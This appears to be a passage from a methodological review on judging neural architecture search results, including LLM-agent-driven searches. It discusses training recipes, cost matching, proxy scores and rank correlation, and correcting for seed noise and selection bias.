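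To see what raised accuracy, they trained eight random DARTS architectures under ten training recipes. The simplest recipe used no special techniques. The fullest used stronger augmentation, extra regularisation, auxiliary outputs, 1,500 training epochs instead of 600, and a wider network (which, strictly, changes the architecture too). Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between these two recipes, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result of the time.

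A search could gain little accuracy in the DARTS space. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from it with the usual recipe, and accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS cell, at 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above that mean. When they replaced most of the operations with deliberately poor choices, such as plain 11 × 11 convolutions, the distribution of accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points. The hand-designed layout around the cells seems to account for most of the accuracy.

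Rankings are fragile in so narrow a range. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures from two different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, which means that about 74% of pairs kept their order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also trained 32 architectures with 8 cells, as DARTS does in its search, and again with 20, as in its final test. Tau was 0.54, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places. Changing the seed alone shuffled the ranking at least as much, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from noise, although Yang and colleagues attribute the changes to depth.

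These results describe methods from 2018 and 2019, nearly all of them close relatives of DARTS. Researchers have since built tabular benchmarks, which store the score of every architecture in a small space. NAS-Bench-101 holds 423,000 architectures. NAS-Bench-301 covers the DARTS space with a model that was trained on about 60,000 scored architectures and predicts the scores of the rest. With such benchmarks, a research group can repeat a search hundreds of times under one training recipe, using very little compute. But these benchmarks cannot score code that an agent has just invented, and Jeong and colleagues point out that the benchmarks kept most NAS research within the same kind of image cell.

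Search spaces have also become broader. The average architecture is a strong baseline in the DARTS space but a very weak one in einspace, where it misclassifies about nine in ten AddNIST images. A large gain over the average is therefore less impressive in a broad space, where random search and human designs are more informative baselines.

### Matching size, compute, data and time

To say that an architecture is better at equal cost, someone has to choose the cost. The usual choices are these:

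- **Parameters**, another name for weights. Equal numbers mean roughly equal memory for storing the networks. They do not mean equal work, because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in an image.
- **Training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. For a standard transformer this is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. It suits the question of which design makes the most of a fixed amount of arithmetic.
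- **Tokens**, or training examples for other kinds of data. Equal numbers show which architecture learns more from the same data, whatever the cost of processing it.
- **Running time**, in training or in use. This is closest to what a user pays for, but it depends on the hardware and on how well someone has optimised the code. A new operation often runs slowly for reasons that have nothing to do with its merit.

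The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In a made-up example, architecture A has a perplexity of 20.0 after training on 10 billion tokens and B has 20.5, so A is better on equal data. But A trains at half the speed. In the time B takes to train on 10 billion tokens, A trains on only 5 billion and reaches a perplexity of 22, so B is better on equal time. Both results are correct, but the equal-data comparison matters more to someone short of data, and the equal-time comparison matters more to someone short of processors.

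Real networks can also rank differently by number of weights than by number of operations. Jeong and colleagues compared AgentNAS with GAEA DARTS, a later variant of DARTS, on ten tasks. On six of them, the AgentNAS network had more weights but needed fewer operations per input. On one of these, finding cosmic-ray marks in telescope images, the AgentNAS network had 11.2 million weights and needed 8.4 billion operations, while the GAEA DARTS network had 0.4 million weights and needed 14.3 billion operations. Matching the two by weights would mean shrinking the AgentNAS network, while matching them by operations would mean enlarging it.

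The amount of training can change which architecture comes out best, even when every architecture gets the same amount. Li and Talwalkar trained the cells from four DARTS searches for 100 epochs and again for 600. The cell that was best at 100 epochs, with 7.51% error, was the worst at 600, with 3.05%. The cell that was best at 600 epochs had been third at 100. Short training runs favour architectures that learn quickly, so an evaluator should ask for results at the training length that users will use, or at several lengths.

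### A checklist

Lindauer and Hutter turned their advice into a one-page *NAS Best Practices Checklist* (2021) for authors and reviewers. Someone judging a published search can use the checklist's 16 items as questions.

Did the authors release:

1. the code that trained the final architectures?
2. the code for the search space?
3. the final training settings and random seeds?
4. the code for the search method?
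5. the search method's own settings and seeds?

In comparing methods, did they:

6. use the same dataset, split, search space, training code and settings for every method?
7. control for hardware, software versions and running time?
8. remove or replace components one at a time, to see which ones matter?
9. evaluate every method's output by the same protocol?
10. show performance over the course of the search, as well as at the end?
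11. compare with random search?
12. repeat the runs and report the seeds?
13. use tabular or predictive benchmarks for the detailed tests?

Did they report:

14. how they tuned the settings, and what that cost?
15. the time for the whole procedure, including the choice among finalists?
16. every other detail of the set-up?

Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new neural architecture search (NAS) methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its result exactly.

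Item 15 is easy to get wrong. If a method runs $k$ searches of length $T_{search}$ and spends $T_{valid}$ on testing each result, the cost of finding the architecture is

$$k \times (T_{search} + T_{valid})$$

The four GPU-days usually quoted for DARTS on CIFAR-10 cover four searches of one GPU-day each. Liu and colleagues used about one more GPU-day to choose among the four resulting cells. Li and Talwalkar used six more because they trained each cell for 600 epochs, which brought their total to ten.

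The checklist is designed for comparing search methods. It doesn't include a comparison with the average architecture, although Lindauer and Hutter recommend that baseline in their paper, and it has no item on human designs or the size of the final networks. An evaluation of the architecture itself should cover all three.

### AgentNAS as a test case

Jeong and colleagues make claims about networks, architectures and search methods together. In the first phase of AgentNAS, a language model proposes up to 160 architectures with their recipes, and the system gives each a shortened training run. It then turns the best one into a template with interchangeable parts, and an evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of those parts. The pipeline makes every choice using validation scores, without access to test scores.

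AgentNAS has the best result on 11 of 17 tasks across two collections of varied problems, with 8 of 10 in NAS-Bench-360 and 3 of 7 in Unseen NAS. The Unseen NAS comparison was strict because Jeong and colleagues compared their one system with the best of six conventional methods on each task. The search did not use the test data, so the scores are sound evidence about the particular networks that AgentNAS produced. They are weaker evidence about anything more general, because the main tables report one run per task and take the other methods' scores from other papers.

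Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with ten seeds, including three on which AgentNAS had led. On Language, where the network identifies the language of encoded words, AgentNAS's error was 0.49% in the main table but averaged 2.10% in the repeated runs, so it no longer led the best rival, at 2.08%. On Spherical, which uses photographs distorted by projection onto a sphere, its error rose from 38.7% to 45.2% but stayed below the best rival's 48.2%. It also kept its lead on Darcy Flow, a problem in fluid physics. Its other eight leads each come from a single run.

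Copied baselines add uncertainty that more AgentNAS runs cannot remove. The paper contains three different error rates for one human design, WideResNet-16-4, on Spherical: 85.8% in the main table, 76.3% as the einspace team reported it, and 71.7% when Jeong and colleagues trained it themselves. This 14-point spread is far larger than the 3-point lead AgentNAS keeps on this task after ten seeds.

Jeong and colleagues controlled for the recipe better than most such papers do. In one control, they kept the first architecture the language model proposed and let the model tune only its recipe for 160 evaluations. On CIFARTile, where the network counts the distinct classes among four tiled photographs, this tuning reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%. Searching over both architecture and recipe with the same number of evaluations reduced it to 11.2%. The joint search did better on five of the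 six tasks, so recipe tuning alone cannot explain the gains. However, the model's first architecture is a weak baseline, and a good human design tuned for 160 evaluations would have been a stronger one.

In the other control, they retrained the final AgentNAS architectures with einspace's recipe:

| Architecture and recipe | Spherical error | CIFARTile error |
|---|---|---|
| einspace architecture, einspace recipe | 66.4% | 37.2% |
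| AgentNAS architecture, einspace recipe | 58.8% | 18.0% |
| AgentNAS architecture, AgentNAS recipe | 38.7% | 8.5% |

On CIFARTile, about two-thirds of AgentNAS's lead over einspace remains when both architectures use the same recipe. On Spherical, only about a quarter remains, and the other 20 points appear only with AgentNAS's own recipe. Under the shared recipe, the AgentNAS architectures beat einspace's on four of the six tasks. The comparison lacks a test of einspace's architecture with AgentNAS's recipe, which would show whether the new recipe helps any architecture or mainly the one it was designed for.

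Network size explains only part of the difference in error. For the three tasks with the largest gap in number of weights, Jeong and colleagues reran the whole pipeline with network size capped at that of the GAEA DARTS network. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 15.5% to 18.1%, still well below GAEA's 24.0%. On the other two tasks, the smaller networks did better than the unrestricted ones.

AgentNAS's search evaluated at most 320 candidates, while einspace's evaluated 500 or 1,000. However, AgentNAS often took longer to run. On AddNIST it took 78 hours, compared with 55 for einspace's evolution, though on different hardware. AgentNAS also used far more GPU-hours than GAEA DARTS on CIFAR-100, 285 compared with 9.5, again on different processors.

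Inside the template, random search and evolution each won on three of six tasks, so little of the search's gain comes from the evolutionary algorithm and more comes from the template. Over ten seeds, the template search significantly improved on the language model's best design in three of the six tasks. That comparison gives the full pipeline up to twice as many evaluations, so Jeong and colleagues also tested spending the extra evaluations on more proposals from the language model. With equal totals, switching to the template search won for several combinations of task and language model, but not all.

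## Scoring thousands of candidates cheaply

A search can propose far more candidates than there is time to train fully. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, searched for sequence models made of spiking neurons, which exchange on-off pulses instead of continuous numbers. In each of ten rounds, a language model wrote programs until 1,080 had passed basic checks. Training one candidate on the two search tasks took about 21 GPU-hours, so training all 10,800 would have taken one GPU about 26 years. The team trained only 151, which they chose using a score that took less compute.

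A proxy score is a measurement that takes less compute than full training and testing and is used in their place. Searches often use several in sequence. The search in this example spent its 21 GPU-hours on short training runs of small models, which are also a proxy. Zhao and colleagues then retrained three finalists at full scale.

### Comparing two rankings

A proxy score doesn't need to predict the final accuracy. It only needs to put the candidates in the right order, and the usual measure of this is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of architectures, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that the proxy and full training put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. For $n$ architectures without ties,

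$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here are five invented architectures with two invented proxies:

| Architecture | Accuracy after full training | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.2% | 66 | 70 |
| B | 94.9% | 65 | 67 |
| C | 94.1% | 68 | 62 |
| D | 92.6% | 61 | 60 |
| E | 90.3% | 54 | 64 |

Five architectures make ten pairs. Proxy 1 wrongly ranks C above A and B but gets the other eight pairs right, so its tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Proxy 2 wrongly ranks E above C and D, and its tau is also 0.6. But a search that keeps only the top candidate would get the third-best architecture with proxy 1 and the best with proxy 2.

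The problem grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a proxy ranks 1,000 architectures perfectly except that it reverses the order of the best 20. Only 190 of 499,500 pairs are wrong, so tau is above 0.999, yet the architecture it ranks first is actually the twentieth best. The lost accuracy may be small if the top 20 are nearly equal, which is common in narrow search spaces. An evaluator should check the final accuracy of the proxy's top-ranked architectures as well as tau. Some papers instead report Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the two rankings. It has the same range and weakness as tau, and is usually higher on the same data.

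### Tables of trained architectures

Measuring a proxy's tau requires a set of fully trained architectures, which the tabular benchmarks supply. NAS-Bench-101 uses cells with up to seven nodes and three kinds of operation, and it trained each architecture three times on CIFAR-10 for up to 108 epochs. NAS-Bench-201 records the accuracy of 15,625 architectures throughout 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet. Only 6,466 of these architectures are distinct, and the rest are the same networks written in another way.

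Researchers can use these learning curves to check what a search would have chosen if it had stopped every run at epoch 20. NAS-Bench-301 is a weaker standard because its scores are predictions from a carefully fitted model, so agreement with it shows only that one proxy matches another.

In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) computed and stored 13 training-free scores for 44,798 architectures, on 28 combinations of search space and task. They estimate that a search experiment that would spend nine hours computing such scores takes under a minute with the stored values.

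### Short training and small models

The most direct way to save computation is to train each candidate for less time. Duvvuri, Vysyaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation*, trained 1,900 architectures written by a language model for a single epoch each. They compared average accuracy between prompts to find out how many example architectures a prompt should include. They call the one-epoch score noisy and don't use it to rank individual architectures. Averaging reduces random error, but short runs still favour architectures that learn quickly.

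Using the shape of the learning curve as well as its last value can reduce this bias. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first ranked all of NAS-Bench-201 without any training. It then took the learning curves of 1,000 of the architectures over the first 30 of 200 epochs, extrapolated each curve to a final accuracy, and fitted a model that predicts where the first ranking was wrong. On CIFAR-100, the average accuracy of the architecture it picked rose from 71.09% to 73.32%, compared with 73.37% for the best available architecture. In the DARTS space, it assigned the curves to the wrong architectures as a control, and the improvement disappeared.

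This reportedly takes about 1% of the compute needed to train the whole space. However, 1,000 runs of 30 epochs use as much compute as 150 full training runs, which may be more than a project that designs language models can do in total.

Shrinking the model also saves computation, as in the DARTS search, but the ranking of the small models may not hold for the full-size ones. Changing the type of network can alter the ranking more. Zhao and colleagues took 97 architectures from the ASI-Arch search and trained an ordinary and a spiking version of each on the same text. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.30, so about 65% of pairs of architectures kept their order. Scoring ordinary versions in a search for spiking models would have saved little effort and often misled the designers.

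### Shared weights

Weight sharing avoids training each candidate separately by making every candidate a part of one large network. At each training step, the search picks a candidate, runs a batch of data through that part of the network and updates only the weights there.

Each weight has to work for many candidates. A filter that works well after a pooling operation may work badly after another filter, so the shared value is a compromise between the two. This compromise hurts some architectures more than others, which can change how they rank by score.

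Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested how well shared weights rank architectures in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. They trained each of only 32 recurrent language-model cells separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. Then they trained a set of shared weights ten times with different seeds and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from separate training. Kendall's tau averaged −0.004, so on average the shared weights ranked the cells no better than chance. Single runs ranged from −0.116 to 0.282.

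The rankings were somewhat more accurate for image networks. In samples of up to 200 architectures, with true scores taken from NAS-Bench-101, tau averaged 0.441 in the space with three nodes per cell. It fell as cells grew, to 0.195 with seven nodes, where about 60% of pairs were in the right order.

They also tested whether the poor ranking harms the search. They ran ENAS and NAO, which is based on performance prediction, ten times each in the seven-node space, then repeated the searches using true accuracies from the table instead of shared-weight scores.

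| | ENAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, shared weights | 91.83% | 92.59% |
| Mean accuracy, true scores | 93.54% | 93.08% |
| Best rank in ten searches, shared weights | 96,939 | 19,552 |
| Best rank in ten searches, true scores | 4,610 | 3,543 |

The average architecture in this space reaches 90.93% accuracy and the best one 95.06%. The best of ten ENAS searches had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random draws when the searches used shared weights, and a 90% chance when they used true scores. For NAO, the chances were 62% and 92%. In the shared-weight runs, NAO always ended with an architecture from its random starting pool, so the search contributed nothing.

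The comparison leaves out the compute needed to get true scores. Someone else had already trained the architectures used here, but a real search would have to train every candidate. The result also depends on how the shared weights are trained. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Bender and co-workers that found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10. That study dropped random paths during training and estimated the correlation from a small sample of architectures. Even a weak ranking may be enough to avoid the worst candidates, which would explain how random search with weight sharing could match DARTS.

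### Learned performance predictors

A performance predictor learns from the architectures that the search has already trained, using a description of each architecture as the input and its measured score as the target. It then estimates scores for untrained candidates.

Zhao and colleagues describe each candidate with 21 numbers, such as its parameter count, its depth, and how strongly it responds to test inputs before training. The predictor's first examples are 20 designs by human experts. In each round it scores all 1,080 new candidates, and the search trains at most 16 that are both novel and have a high predicted score. The search adds the results of this training to the predictor's examples for the next round.

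A predictor is weakest at the start, when it has the fewest examples. In smaller searches on one text dataset, Zhao and colleagues compared starting from only the 20 expert designs with first training a varied batch of new candidates as well, using the same total training budget. After six rounds, the best score was 0.68 with the extra batch and 0.56 without it, on a scale where the strongest expert design gets 0.5. The search without the batch never caught up, probably because poor early predictions led it to train less useful candidates, which then became the examples for later predictions.

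The predictor alone helped modestly. When Zhao and colleagues sampled candidates from the language model without evolution, selecting them with the predictor lowered the best perplexity from 57.5 to 57.3. Using predictions to guide evolution as well lowered it to 56.2. These figures pool three runs per variant, so the first difference could easily be chance.

Agent-driven search is also difficult for predictors because they can only generalise from the architectures they were trained on, and the search is meant to find new ones. More data may not fix this. If a new mechanism doesn't change the 21 numbers, two candidates that differ only in that mechanism get the same predicted score.

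### Scores computed without training

The fastest scores need no training. A program builds the network with random starting weights, passes one small batch of data through it and measures some property of the response. SynFlow, for example, measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. NASWOT compares which units switch on for each image and gives a higher score when these patterns differ more. Krishnakumar and colleagues needed an average of 2.6 seconds per score on ordinary processors. By comparison, *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) reports that training 100 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10 took over 15 GPU-hours, or about nine minutes each.

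Counting parameters takes even less compute and works about as well as many of these scores. In the tests by Krishnakumar and colleagues, NASWOT and the number of arithmetic operations had the highest rank correlations with accuracy across all benchmarks. Two other scores, SNIP and GraSP, did well on NAS-Bench-201, but on other benchmarks they did worse on average than parameter and operation counts. On a few tasks, such as predicting the layout of a room, every score did badly.

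Parameter counts work well as a score because cells with more convolutions tend to be more accurate under a fixed training recipe. In a cell-based space, convolutions have weights but pooling and plain copying don't, so counting parameters is close to counting convolutions. Some elaborate scores may measure little more than parameter count. Yang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SynFlow behaves like a smooth parameter counter.

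Newer scores rank NAS-Bench-201 much better than this. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 19 baselines there under one protocol, rerunning nearly all of them. They used each score to pick the best of 3,000 random architectures, repeated this five times, and averaged the accuracy of the picks:

| Score | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of pick, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of pick, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.578 | 93.71% | 70.73% |
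| SynFlow | 0.571 | 93.58% | 71.47% |
| NASWOT | 0.556 | 92.05% | 68.74% |
| MeCo | 0.746 | 93.12% | 69.42% |
| AZ-NAS | 0.741 | 93.60% | 69.99% |
| T-CET | 0.644 | 93.99% | 72.12% |
| CoRA-NAS, before any training | 0.786 | 93.52% | 71.09% |
| Best available | | 94.33% | 73.37% |

MeCo has a far higher tau than parameter count but picked a worse architecture on both datasets. The comparison includes 17 published scores besides parameter and operation counts, and of these only T-CET picked a better architecture than parameter count did on CIFAR-10. Many of the gaps are within the variation between the five repeats, and several scores picked better architectures than parameter count did on the shrunken ImageNet. Still, a tau of 0.75 doesn't ensure a better choice than a tau of 0.58.

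Parameter count is also a strong baseline in a search space where architectures differ only in layer width. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy there was 0.824, compared with 0.747 for the training-free stage of CoRA-NAS. Adding early learning curves raised CoRA-NAS's correlation to 0.894.

Other recent papers on new scores describe similar weaknesses in the older ones. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) says the older scores don't consistently beat parameter and operation counts. *InTrain* (2026) notes that their correlations vary between datasets and search spaces, and *FENAS* (2026) attributes this to each score capturing only one local property of an architecture. All three have a reason to stress these weaknesses because they propose replacements, but Krishnakumar and colleagues had no new score to promote and found much the same.

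### Tuning to one small space

Nearly every paper on training-free scores reports results on NAS-Bench-201, because researchers can look up each architecture's accuracy there without training it. A new score that does badly on this benchmark is unlikely to be published, while researchers try small variations on one that does well. Even if every paper is sound, over several years this process selects for methods that suit the benchmark's 6,466 small image classifiers, which are all built from one kind of cell.

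The effect appears when researchers apply a method to another search space. In tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, AZ-NAS, the strongest earlier training-free ranker, has an average Spearman correlation of 0.897 on NAS-Bench-201 but 0.676 on NAS-Bench-101, though both consist of cell-based image classifiers for CIFAR-10. Their own method falls from 0.946 to 0.715, even though it uses early learning curves. They also report that it does poorly on a set of recurrent language models.

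A high tau from an image benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a proxy works for an agent-driven search on language models. The researchers running the search could provide better evidence by drawing 20 or 30 of its candidates at random, including some that the proxy rejected, and training them fully. They could then report how the ranking after full training compares with the proxy's ranking. Sampling only the proxy's top-ranked candidates would leave out good ones that it ranked too low.

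### A language model as judge

Agent-driven systems have added another kind of score, in which a language model reads the code or the written idea and rates its quality, novelty or chance of success. ASI-Arch includes this rating in each candidate's fitness. Other systems use such ratings only to decide which proposals to train.

A judge that screens proposals can reject good ideas, but those that pass are still scored on their training results. When the judge's rating is part of the fitness score, a candidate can rise in the ranking because its description is persuasive, and the search will then produce more candidates like it.

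A judge may well be good at spotting mathematical errors or operations that would run too slowly, because those can be checked on paper. But experts often have to train a model to find out whether a new mechanism will lower its loss, which is the reason for running a search at all. A judge built on the same language model as the proposer may also share the proposer's preferences and blind spots. There is little published evidence on how well judges' ratings rank trained architectures, so an evaluator should give the ratings little weight until someone has measured their tau, as with any other proxy.

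### Context-First DeltaNet

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these proxies in one search. Its 16 research agents all run on the same language model, GPT-6 Astra, but each has a written profile of a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or data streaming. The agents tried to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent linear-attention design.

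In each of the 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change and two others reviewed it, one for mathematical soundness and computational demands, the other for novelty and research value. If the proposal passed, another agent wrote the code, and the system trained a model of about 150 million parameters with a fixed amount of computation and scored it. This produced 63 candidates. The other 17 proposals failed or were rejected along the way, and without training the rejected ones, nobody can tell how many were good ideas.

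The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a memory vector to GDN2's memory matrix. The vector contributes the same information to every query, while the matrix contributes information specific to each query. When their combined prediction of a value is wrong, the model corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct the remaining error.

The search score, called utility, averages three improvements over GDN2, each divided by a fixed scale. One is the loss on two text collections, WikiText and LAMBADA. The second is accuracy on 256 questions from each of eight common-sense tests. The third is retrieval, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a long text. After the search, Liu, An and colleagues ran the complete tests:

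| Test at 150 million parameters | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, search proxy | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Retrieval, full test | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| Common sense, search proxy | 44.5% | 44.6% |
| Common sense, full test | 43.6% | 43.3% |
| WikiText perplexity, full test | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| LAMBADA perplexity, full test | 54.7 | 52.3 |

The retrieval gain was 21 points on the proxy but only 4 on the full test. The full test includes some longer texts, but they account for little of the difference, because the gain was only 5 points over the lengths that both tests share.

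The scoring method matters much more. In the full test, the model has to write the whole answer itself. In the proxy, the evaluator supplies the first token of the answer and checks whether the model predicts each later token when given the correct tokens before it. On the simplest of the four retrieval tasks, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98.4% on the proxy but 1.0% on the full test, while GDN2 scored 25.0% on the proxy and 19.2% on the full test. The proxy therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, probably because CFDN can often continue an answer but can't produce the beginning. On the second task, CFDN's advantage held in the full test, where it scored 81.0% against GDN2's 45.6% at 2,000 tokens.

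The retrieval proxy also had the most influence on which candidate won. Estimates of the three scales from the paper's published scores imply that retrieval supplied about three-quarters of CFDN's utility of 1.04. Replacing the proxy values with the differences from the full tests at the same lengths would reduce that utility to about 0.3. CFDN might still have won, since the other candidates' proxy scores could be inflated too, but the full tests cover only CFDN, one model from another search and the human-designed baselines.

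This also weakens the paper's claim that the team's organisation helps the search. Liu, An and colleagues reran the search with parts of that organisation removed and reported that the best utility fell to 0.54 without the scientific profiles, 0.56 without private memory and 0.76 when the agents simply took turns. Each figure comes from a single search and relies on the same retrieval proxy. The full team may have been better at finding good architectures, or it may by chance have found one that the proxy scores too highly.

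They also tested what happens when the search optimises language modelling alone:

| Objective of the search | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common sense | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling only | 34.6 | 46.4 | 42.3% | 26.7% |
| All three parts | 33.8 | 52.3 | 43.3% | 29.8% |

The model from the language-modelling search did much better on LAMBADA and worse on the other three full tests. Its common-sense score was also below GDN2's 43.6%. Liu, An and colleagues conclude that gains in language modelling may not extend to other abilities, since perplexity averages over many tokens and only a few of them decide whether an answer is right. This is a sound warning for the many agent systems that use a single language-modelling score. But on the simplest retrieval task, the same model beat CFDN at every length, by 33.4% to 1.0% at 4,000 tokens, even though CFDN's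 search objective also included a retrieval score, which was flawed.

Liu, An and colleagues then trained CFDN and three earlier designs at 1.3 billion parameters, again with equal computation. CFDN had the best average in every category. Its perplexity was 15.7 on WikiText and 11.0 on LAMBADA, against 16.1 and 11.2 for GDN2. It scored 54.5% on common sense, against GDN2's 52.7%, and no longer failed the simplest retrieval task at 4,000 tokens. Its lead over GDN2 on the full retrieval test shrank to 0.4 points, at 67.3% against 66.9%. On six retrieval tests that used real documents and had played no part in the search, it scored 33.4%, against 33.2% for the best earlier design.

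These results also give a small check on 150-million-parameter models as a proxy for larger ones. The four designs ranked in the same order at both sizes on LAMBADA and on the full retrieval test. On common sense, the order reversed completely, with GDN2 going from first to last. Scores from the small models could therefore give a search some guidance on language modelling and retrieval, but their common-sense scores were not useful.

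The paper lists one training seed, 3407, for both model sizes, and its tables give one result per model with no measure of spread. The leads of 0.4 and 0.2 points in retrieval could easily disappear or reverse with another seed. The improvement in language modelling has better support because it appears on both texts and at both sizes, but it is also based on only one trained network per design and size.

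## Correcting for noise and for picking the best

Luck in training or testing can produce a lead as small as CFDN's 0.4 points in retrieval. Seed noise is the spread in one architecture's scores between random seeds. Test-sampling noise is the error in a score that comes from which questions the test happens to contain.

### Measuring the noise

One trained network is enough to estimate test-sampling noise. If the network gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error) is

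$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the DARTS cell, with an error of 2.76% on 10,000 images, this gives 0.16 percentage points.

Seed noise has no such formula, so someone has to measure it by training the architecture several times, testing every copy on the same test set and taking the standard deviation of the scores. For the DARTS cell, this was 0.09 points. A larger test set doesn't reduce seed noise, and using more seeds doesn't reduce test-sampling noise because every retrained copy is tested on the same 10,000 images.

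Language models can be much noisier. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds, and accuracy on individual benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 points between seeds. The variation was still large when only the starting weights changed and the training data stayed in the same order. Perplexity on WikiText was among the few steadier measures.

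Averages over many benchmarks vary less, because some of the swings cancel. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of 0.25. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be half the measured value or several times larger. Ten runs would narrow that range to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured value.

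### Comparing like with like

When two networks take the same test, much of the test-sampling noise drops out of the comparison, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If the new network alone gets $b$ questions right and the old one alone gets $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

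In the earlier example of two networks tested on the same 10,000 images, $b$ was 110 and $c$ was 80. The lead was 0.30 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. If each network had been tested on a different set of 10,000 images, the standard error would have been 0.24, and the same lead would have been unconvincing.

Training runs can also be paired by giving both models the same seed and the same data in the same order. The 3-billion-parameter experiment compared ordinary training with training that began with a short phase on artificial bracket sequences. That phase added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three seeds. The standard deviation of these gains was about 0.12, half that of the scores themselves. On BLiMP, a grammar test, pairing was not enough, because the effect still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Pairing may also reduce noise less for two very different architectures, since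 they can share a data order but not their starting weights.

If a run is too expensive to repeat, matched pairs of runs at several sizes can partly replace repeated seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), a follow-up at much larger scale, tested Canon layers, which add short connections between neighbouring tokens. A run at 8 billion parameters cost roughly $100,000, so the study used two learning rates in each of four settings, with no repeats. Each of the eight pairs compared a model with Canon layers to one without, using the same seed, data order and learning rate. In all eight pairs, the model with Canon layers had the higher average over 13 benchmarks. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256.

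### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose an architecture is truly 0.2 points better than its rival and seed noise is also 0.2 points. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when there is no difference (5% significance), and should detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). The number of training runs for each architecture is then roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

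where $\sigma$ is the seed noise and $\delta$ the true gain. The constants come from the bell curve, 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. With $\sigma = \delta$ this gives 15.7, so each architecture needs about 16 runs. A gain of 0.1 points would need 63 runs of each. A gain of 0.4 would need five or six, after a correction for having to estimate the noise from so few. If pairing brought the noise in the difference down to 0.12 points, five or six pairs would be enough for the 0.2-point gain.

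### The best of a thousand

All of this assumes that someone picked the two architectures before seeing any scores. But a search reports whichever candidate scored highest, and luck has usually inflated that score.

Imagine 1,000 architectures that are all equally good, each trained once, with seed noise of 0.2 points. The best of them will appear about 0.65 points better than the average, and when someone retrains it the expected advantage is zero. This is selection bias, also known as the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of candidates:

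| Equally good candidates | Expected lead of the best, in units of noise | Lead with noise of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 |

In an ordinary significance test that ignored the other 999 candidates, the probability of a 0.65-point lead arising by chance would be about one in a thousand.

Real candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true qualities of the candidates have standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $e$, the share of a measured lead that should survive retesting is

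$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Multiplying the lead by this share is called shrinkage. With a true spread of 0.1 points and noise of 0.2, the share is 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. The best of 1,000 such candidates would appear 0.72 points above the average but would really be about 0.14 above it.

The variance of the measured scores is the sum of the true variance and the noise variance, so once the noise is known, the true spread can be estimated by subtraction. In Yang, Esperança and Carlucci's figures for the DARTS space, 214 random architectures had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Changing the seed moved accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which corresponds to seed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12. About three quarters of the measured variance therefore comes from true differences between architectures, and the same share of an architecture's lead over the mean should remain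 after retraining. Their best architecture was 0.53 points above the mean, so after retraining it should be about 0.4 points above.

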